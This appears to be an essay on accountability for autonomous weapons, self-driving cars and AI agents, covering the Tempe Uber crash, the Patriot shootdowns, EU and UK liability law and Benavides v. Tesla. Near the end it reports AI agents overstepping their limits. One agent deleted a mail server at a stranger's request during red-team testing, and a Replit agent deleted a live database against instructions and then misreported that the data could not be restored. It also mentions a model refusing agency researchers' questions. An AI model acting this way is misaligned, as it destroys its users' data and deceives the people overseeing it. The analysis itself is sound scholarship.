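1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A commander who orders automatic mode for the whole period can hardly deny knowing that somebody will probably die. Whether this knowledge helps a prosecutor may depend on what counts as one attack. The ICRC's view is that an attack begins at activation. On that view, a single activation lasting 200 nights might be one attack that is almost certain to kill a civilian, while 200 nightly orders would be 200 attacks, each unlikely to do so. Even if a death were almost certain, the prosecutor would still have to show that the commander directed the attack at civilians or knew that the incidental harm would be clearly excessive.

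### How much a commander must understand

If guilt depends on knowledge, commanders may protect themselves from blame by not asking questions. Saxon therefore holds that ignorance of a system's capabilities must not be an excuse, and that commanders will have to understand those capabilities well to lead units that use such weapons. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* asks for "epistemic competence", which includes knowing the limits of a system's training data, its blind spots and the ways it fails. On this view, a commander who cannot explain when the system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

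Jenks doubts that armed forces can inform every commander so well. His example is a weapon that keeps learning new targets from radar images while it circles. Some unpredictability may even be deliberate, because a predictable weapon is easier to counter. The commander also might not share the risk tolerance that the designers built in.

The two positions are compatible if the required knowledge is practical. A commander needs to know where and in what conditions the system was tested, how often it misidentified civilians as targets, and what it does when it loses contact, but not how a neural network stores what it has learned. If nobody can answer such questions about a weapon that keeps learning, the commander should keep it away from civilians.

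Miller adds that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. Superiors, in turn, must train commanders, which in the harbour would have included passing on the rain warning.

Geoffrey Corn proposes that when soldiers and commanders are not at fault, the officer in charge of procurement should be criminally liable for a weapon that fails to perform as approved. Saxon accepts this for an officer who knowingly approved a flawed weapon, or recklessly approved one without checking it, but otherwise rejects it as criminal liability without fault.

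Commanders can face consequences short of prison for careless ignorance. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. Removing a commander requires less proof than convicting her of a war crime and implies less about her character, so it is a better response to one who never asked about the tests.

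### What a log can prove

Investigators have to establish what a commander knew, and *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that machines can make this easier. People under fire make decisions based on fear, memory and partial information, and leave little trace of their reasoning. An AI-enabled system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. The chapter claims that such records can "sharpen" accountability, but insists that reconstructing a decision is different from having someone answer for it.

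Saxon would also require weapons to record the commander's intended target, the expected civilian harm and military advantage, the precautions taken, and what the commander could foresee about the weapon's performance. He expects that having to enter this information would also make commanders think more carefully. It might, but busy officers could equally get used to pasting in the same text each time.

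A log is good evidence of what appeared on a screen and when, but weaker evidence of what anyone understood. Saxon acknowledges that commanders may receive far more data than they can absorb, so a warning on page 40 of a file does not prove that the commander knew. It may prove that the commander *should* have known, which matters for command responsibility but not, at the ICC, for a direct charge. Logs can also clear people. In the harbour, the log would show that the commander extended the firing area and that no warning about rain had reached the commander's screen.

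## Operators and supervisors

The harbour log would also place the operator beside a working stop button for the nine seconds before the gun fired. On paper, that makes the operator the last person who could have saved the fishermen. Whether it amounted to control depends on what else the operator had in those nine seconds. (Operators run a machine and supervisors watch over it, but one person often does both, and most of what follows applies to either.)

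### Four requirements

A person has operational control over a machine's action if they have four things at the same time: relevant information, enough time to use it, a working means to intervene, and permission to use that means. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' terms, information, time and means make up ability, and permission is authority.

A formal power to veto may supply none of these. Suppose the navy's rules say that the operator may veto any shot.

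| Requirement | How the operator could lack it despite the rule |
|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows the word "hostile" and no camera picture, so the operator has nothing to compare it with |
| Time | The gun fires after nine seconds, and the operator has three screens to watch |
| Means | The stop button works through a radio link that fails in storms |
| Permission | The base commander has told crews never to stop the gun without telephoning first |

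All four defects could exist together even if the wording of the rule stayed the same. In the original harbour case, the button worked and the operator was free to press it, but lacked time and information. Forty minutes earlier, when the harbour radio reported that fishing boats were coming in, the operator met all four requirements for passing the message on.

Some of these requirements are easier to check than others. An inspector can check whether operators have permission by reading their orders and asking what happened to the last person who used it. A stop button has to be tested under realistic conditions. Missing information is easier to overlook, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a reviewer may seem ineffective only because the interface hid the evidence. Whether operators have enough time is the hardest to judge, because nine seconds are much less useful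 to someone who has spent six hours watching a machine make no mistakes.

### Automation bias

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study of a missile-defence system, defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias may stop monitoring the machine properly, or may accept its recommendations without thinking. The harbour operator would do the first by not looking at the warning, and the second by accepting the "hostile" label and ignoring a camera picture showing fishing nets.

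More reliable machines can be harder to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research that found people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The board calls this kind of inadequate monitoring "automation complacency."

Relying on a machine is a bias only if the reliance is unwarranted. Douer and Meyer's calculations showed that a perfectly rational operator would nearly always defer to a weapon that was much better than the operator at identifying targets. An operator may also trust a machine too much because nobody has disclosed its faults. Calling this "bias" implies a flaw in the operator's thinking, when the mistake may have begun with whoever wrote the training course.

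### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, but blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology, even though that operator had only limited control over what happened.

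One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

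Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that people looked at their actions in isolation from the control room's design and the managers' decisions. She also thinks this differs from ordinary scapegoating, because the system's structure directs blame towards the operator. If the machine did what its designers specified, the human looks like the only part that failed.

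She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised accident. Her contrasting case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one. By then investigators had already blamed the manufacturer, and newspapers reported a computer error.

The person blamed may be someone other than the operator. Google attributed all but one of its test cars' accidents between 2015 and 2017 to human drivers, although a surprising number were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven in ways that other motorists did not expect. In the harbour, an inquiry could similarly blame the skipper with the dead transponder.

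The idea combines a claim about control with a claim about blame, and a case may support one without the other. For example, an operator who takes most of the blame may have had considerable control, and one who had very little control may escape blame entirely.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, alone behind the wheel, was employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

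| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
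| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as she takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Several design decisions contributed to this sequence. Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If full permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not use it to reduce the collision's severity.

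The board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

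It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. The company had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had no safety division. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its standard braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the others. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo, but in a British research centre's tests with a crash dummy, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

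Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The prosecutor's office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

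Prosecutors said that she was watching a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's staff messages on a work phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's messaging program helped to distract her. That would strengthen the case against the company, but she would still have had a duty to look at the road.

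Tempe does not fit Elish's description very well when it comes to control. Vasquez had a clear view, a wheel and a brake, and her job was to use them. The Arizona State Law Journal article asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an operator watching the road would not have needed to. She had too little time only because she had looked away, which puts her in much the same position as the drunk driver.

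The operator still deserves some sympathy. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB concluded from the research that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. That would have been a good excuse if her mind had wandered while her eyes were on the road, but it is much weaker because she put a phone within view at the start of the trip.

The claim about blame fits better, at least in criminal law. Uber had months to keep the second operator, review the recordings or change the braking rules, but only Vasquez faced charges. Her negligence does not reduce the company's, just as a sailor who fails to press a stop button is no less to blame because a colleague also failed.

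### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that detects incoming missiles and aircraft and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both men aboard, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first incident. As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, got no answer, and fired.

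They had about one minute to decide. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they could not have known that, and anyone who believes a missile is approaching has a strong reason not to wait.

The Patriot crew's main problem was a lack of information. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second form of identification that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The crew who could fire or hold fire had a narrower picture of the airspace than officers elsewhere.

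Other people's decisions also made the classification less reliable than the crew supposed. The criteria in the computer covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. Hawley adds that operational tests had already revealed problems with misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached operator training. Crews instead learned from Patriot's culture to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

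The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure, which suits a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for the war in Iraq. In 30 days, crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that caught every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would be wrong in about half of its alarms. US crews' actual record was better than that, but two of their eleven engagements still hit friendly aircraft.

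Hawley reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised training that consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since their mistakes stemmed from years of decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

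The authorities largely took that view in the Tornado case. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence by the crew, and that nobody had been charged or disciplined. The crew had the limited control that Elish describes but did not take the blame. Clearing them was probably fair, but the families of the dead airmen might reasonably ask why nobody answered for the missing equipment or for training crews to trust a system with known faults.

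The F/A-18 case is less clear. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not explain how. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. But nobody outside the inquiry can judge whether the soldiers had a good excuse without knowing which procedures they broke.

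The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over what the Patriot system does, and changing the software, displays and training to match. The changes to displays and training matter most. The crew that shot down the Tornado already made the final decision to fire, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have saved the aircraft.

### Experiments on blame and influence

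Accidents like these are too few and too varied to show how people usually assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. But when a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

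This is close to what Elish would predict, and it matters for cases like Tempe, where the car and its operator both failed. The researchers worry that juries will be too lenient towards faulty automation. But jurors who hear weeks of evidence may judge differently from people who read a short description, and the Tornado inquiry shows that investigators with detailed evidence can clear an operator.

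Douer and Meyer tested their measure of human influence in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). Participants sorted items into categories using automated aids of differing quality. The measure's predictions correlated strongly with both how much participants influenced the results and how responsible they felt. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on it too little, in effect taking on more responsibility than they should have, which is the opposite of automation bias.

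In another of their experiments, one person worked with an automated aid while a second watched. The two mostly agreed about how much the human contributed. When something went wrong, the person doing the task tended to attribute it to the aid's characteristics more than to their own limitations, whereas the observer gave too little weight to what the aid could do. The members of an inquiry are also observers, so they may make the same mistake.

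Suryana and colleagues' 2025 interviews with 103 Tesla users showed where the car behaved differently than drivers expected, but interviews cannot measure how quickly a driver would take over. Self-reports may even be misleading, since the slower drivers in George and colleagues' simulator tended to report having *more* control.

These studies can show how people assign blame, how responsible they feel, and how much they influence an outcome, but not how much blame someone deserves. Most participants could mistakenly blame a driver who had no chance to stop. An operator may feel guilty about a shot that nobody could have prevented, or feel no guilt about one they could have stopped by glancing at the screen. Even an accurate measure of influence leaves out what the operator knew and had a duty to do. Vasquez had almost no influence on the car in the five seconds when she was looking down,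 but the prosecutor faulted her for looking away.

### The case for holding operators responsible

The prosecutor in Tempe told the judge that Vasquez had only one job, to watch the road. This is a fair point, because although most people may be unable to stay alert for hours, they can leave a phone in a bag. Excusing every lapse because the job is difficult would also excuse operators who never tried, which would be unfair to those who do.

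Operators who expect to answer for their mistakes may pay more attention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer automation bias errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports holding operators to account, though explaining decisions to an experimenter is very different from facing prison after a death.

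For blame to have this effect, operators must also believe that somebody will notice a lapse. Uber banned phones, but its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The company had never reprimanded Vasquez, and had rewarded her for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017. A criminal charge two and a half years after the crash could do little to make her more vigilant that night. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These measures probably do more to keep operators attentive than the distant prospect of a trial.

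Fear of blame can also push an operator towards the wrong decision. If the navy punishes sailors for stopping the gun during a real attack but never for letting it fire on a civilian boat, they will learn not to stop it. If the navy punishes only wrongful shots, sailors may stop the gun whenever they are unsure, including when an attack boat is approaching.

Operators can most clearly be blamed for neglecting duties they can perform before an emergency, such as arriving rested, testing the stop button, passing on a radio message and reporting that the job is impossible. An operator who tells the navy that nobody can watch three screens and judge a boat in nine seconds has made good use of the little control the job allows. If the navy tells the operator to carry on, whoever gave that instruction bears most of the responsibility for the next missed warning.

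## Companies and other organisations

Sometimes nobody gives that instruction. The operator watches three screens because the staffing plan allows one sailor per shift, and the plan follows from a budget set when the harbour was quiet. Each official made a defensible decision, but the navy as a whole has created a job that nobody can do. An organisation controls things that few of its members control alone: the incentives, the procedures, the budget for checking, and who has the authority to stop the work.

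In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut. Managers on shore had dismissed captains' requests for one. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The manslaughter prosecution still failed in 1990, because English law could convict the company only if a senior individual was personally guilty, and prosecutors could not prove that anyone was. Parliament changed the rule in 2007. A company can now be guilty if it grossly breached its duty of care and the way its senior managers organised its activities was a substantial part of that breach.

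### Groups as agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. They call something an agent if it has goals and a picture of its surroundings, and acts on that picture to pursue those goals. A company can do this through its votes, plans and procedures. Its views may differ from those of its members, as when the weapons board approved automatic mode although every member wanted to reject it. List and Pettit proved that, under a few modest conditions, no procedure can always give consistent answers to several connected questions if it settles each one only by members' opinions on that question. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

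For a group agent to be responsible, they require that:

1. it faces a choice between options that differ morally;
2. it has the understanding and the evidence to judge them; and
3. it has the control needed to choose between them.

The third condition looks hard for a navy to meet, since it acts only through its sailors and officials. Pettit answers with a comparison to boiling water in a sealed flask. One molecule cracks the glass, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a navy that rewards speed and has no procedure for passing on test results makes it very likely that someone will lose a warning, whoever holds the posts. This suggests a rough test for investigators. If a different set of competent people in the same jobs would probably have lost the rain warning too, most of the control lay with the organisation.

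It is less clear whether the harbour case meets the second condition. The testers knew about the rain and the commander knew about the firing area, but nobody knew both. It seems fair to say that the navy had the evidence, because it was all in its own files, and that failing to bring it together was a fault in its procedures.

A sceptic can reply that a company has no feelings, so it cannot suffer punishment in the way Sparrow thinks responsibility requires. By that standard, a company is as poor a candidate as a robot. List himself has pointed out parallels between group agents and AI systems. But an important difference is that a company contains people who can understand a criticism and rewrite the procedure that caused the harm.

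The more practical worry is that blaming the group shields individuals. When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the cost, while the manager who cut the safety budget may already have left with a bonus. List and Pettit reply that even when a group is responsible, its members remain responsible for their own parts in what it did. They also warn that if only individuals could be blamed, people could organise a business so that no individual was ever sufficiently at fault. Their reply is right in principle, because blaming the group need not reduce the blame its members deserve, but it is less reassuring in practice, because prosecutors have limited time and a settlement with the company may end the investigation. The opposite error followed the Tempe crash, when only the operator faced charges.

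### Control after the sale

Civil law can make a company pay without deciding whether it is an agent, and it increasingly uses control to decide which company pays. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive now counts software as a product. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for things people use only for work. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states must write the directive into national law, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.

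Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That is reasonable for a kettle, which the maker cannot change afterwards, but not for a car that receives new software every month. The new directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, a related digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies an update or modifies the product, if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so, or if it is able to supply updates. A company can therefore be liable for a bad update and for failing to send a safety update that it could have sent.

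Suppose the harbour is in an EU country and a court applies the directive to the gun. Unlike the AI Act, the directive does not exclude military products. The manufacturer had released an update for bad weather, which the navy put off installing. One of the directive's recitals excuses manufacturers when an owner does not install an update, but this would not help much if the gun was already defective in rain on the day of the sale. The navy's delay would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the family either, because a third party's contribution does not lower the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer might recover part of the money from the navy later, if national law allows it. The manufacturer's best argument would be that a gun sold for use in a closed zone was not defective, and the court would then have to consider whether use outside the zone was reasonably foreseeable.

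In Matthias's example, the maker of learning lifts could argue in its defence that the software had changed since installation. The directive also weakens this defence, because courts must take into account how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The executive who missed his meeting would still get no compensation, because a missed meeting is neither an injury nor damage to property.

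Control can pass to another company. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. However, the firm can escape liability for defects in parts that the modification did not affect. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

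One drawback is that a company can more easily escape liability for defects that arise after the sale if it sells a product that nobody can update. It would remain liable for defects present at the sale, but its customers would be less safe. Liability rules alone will not prevent this, so safety regulation has to require updates.

### Out of the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility more directly. Once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, a company known as the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who could take control but is not doing so. That person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, even if it drives dangerously.

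The user keeps other duties, which include insurance, seatbelts for children and the security of any load, according to the official notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). The user must also stay awake, in the driving seat and off the phone. If the car issues a "transition demand", telling the user to take over, the immunity normally ends when the time allowed for this runs out. If the car has created a dangerous situation and the user takes the wheel just before a crash, the user is liable only if their own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver. The immunity does not cover people who tamper with a car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to.

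This fits the principle well, because the user can perform nearly all of their remaining duties. It also makes the person in the driving seat difficult to use as a moral crumple zone. The transition demand is the weak point, because a person who has been lawfully ignoring the road needs time to understand it again. If the period is too short, the Act will make them responsible again before they are in control. Vasquez would have had no immunity under the Act, because the Tempe car needed somebody to watch it.

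The company can face fines, orders to change its conduct and orders to compensate victims, and it can commit a crime by misleading regulators about safety. But a company whose software drives dangerously mainly faces civil sanctions, while a person who drives dangerously may go to prison. That may leave a retribution gap for the victim's family. The law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, explains that insurers pay compensation under an Act of 2018.

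None of this protects drivers yet. The British government launched its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* in 2024 and aims to implement the Act in 2027. In *Liability to Licensing* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expected the detailed regulations to arrive during 2026 and 2027.

### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 25 makes another firm the provider if it does any of the following:

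- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that buys software for screening applicants is a deployer. If it instead uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it becomes the provider and takes on all the duties of testing and documentation. This puts responsibility on the firm that chose the risky purpose, but that firm may know very little about how the chatbot works. The original provider must therefore help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid this duty, which seems too easy when the original provider knows that customers ignore the sentence.

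Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the four requirements for an operator's control, but it omits time. An employer could give a trained recruiter full power to overrule the software, assign her 900 applications a day, and argue that it had complied. "Support" ought to cover a manageable workload, but an explicit requirement would be better.

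An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Breaching the duties will also affect compensation claims, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a product defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

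### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Chinese news site ifeng reports these facts in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

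Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. On appeal, they maintain that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash, Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. At trial, they also argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies any defect. At trial, it pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

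In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The split is plausible. McGee had a brake and a clear duty to watch the road, while Tesla had years to decide where Autopilot would run, how it would respond to an inattentive driver and how to advertise it. If Tesla did mislead him, it also weakened his control, since a driver who overestimates a system cannot judge when it is safe to look away. But the 33% figure was the jury's judgment, and another jury could have chosen 20% or 50% on the same evidence.

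Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the compensation, so when a driver cannot pay, the victims go without the driver's share. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the victims the whole amount and would have to recover the driver's share from the driver. Courts under the two systems could therefore make the same findings about who controlled what but place the risk that a driver has no money on different parties.

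Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that very large awards discourage useful innovation. The limit would be about $129 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation, but $387 million if based on the victims' full losses, which would leave the punitive damages unchanged. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

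### Who answers for a software agent

A Tesla has one easily identified manufacturer, but a software agent may run on one company's model, inside another company's application, at a third firm where an employee instructs it.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted permission to run commands. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail. In the paper's terms, an agent's "owner" is the person who sets it up, administers it and can revoke its permissions, its "provider" supplies the model, and a "non-owner" is anyone else who deals with it. To protect a secret, one agent deleted its owner's mail server at a non-owner's request and without the owner's knowledge. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the non-owner, the agent, the owner, the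 developers of the agent software or the model's provider.

The word "owner" suggests more control than these owners had. An agent identified its owner from text in its instructions and messages, which it could not reliably verify, so an impostor could give it orders. The agents also tended to satisfy whoever was most urgent, recent or forceful. An owner therefore had authority over the agent but could not dependably direct it, much like an operator who has a veto but no time to use it.

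Owners controlled what the agent could reach. Shapira and colleagues say the developers gave the agent unrestricted access, but their description of the set-up lists this among the project's own choices. If so, whoever made that choice bears more of the responsibility than the developers. The non-owner's share of responsibility depends on what they could foresee, since asking an agent to delete one message is very different from asking it to destroy a mail server. The provider could have made the model less likely to take drastic steps for strangers, but it could not see this particular server.

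A commercial case from July 2025 is easier to judge. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes without permission. By his account, the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

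| Party | What it controls | What it could have done about the database |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How reliably the model follows instructions | Made the error rarer for all customers |
| Application builder (Replit) | The agent's tools, permissions and backups | Kept the agent away from live data |
| Deploying firm (Lemkin's) | Which data and accounts to connect | Kept a separate backup |
| User (Lemkin) | The request, and how closely to check the work | Told the agent to stop, which he did |

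Replit seems to bear the largest share of the responsibility. Separating the databases prevents this loss however badly the model behaves, and Replit announced that change quickly, which suggests it could have made it earlier. Lemkin gave the model a written instruction that it might not follow, whereas withholding the permission would have stopped the agent. A customer who knew this and connected irreplaceable data anyway would deserve more of the blame.

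The law may divide the loss differently. The EU directive would not cover business records like these, because it excludes data used for professional purposes. Between two businesses, the contract usually decides who bears the loss, and a large supplier can often set a low limit on its liability in terms that a small customer cannot negotiate.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its own conduct did not cause it, or that somebody else was at fault, so Replit and a model maker could still blame each other.

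### Suppliers who restrict military use

A model maker has a reason to restrict its customers' actions if it may share responsibility for them. Such restrictions led to a lawsuit in 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had refused to give the department contractual permission to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk. It also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order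 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The department's case is about reliability, because people could die if a model refused to work during an operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a violation of its terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a company is free to decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can also remove a government but have no say over a supplier's terms of use.

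Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for its views and for keeping its safety limits. In asking for a rehearing, it warned that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

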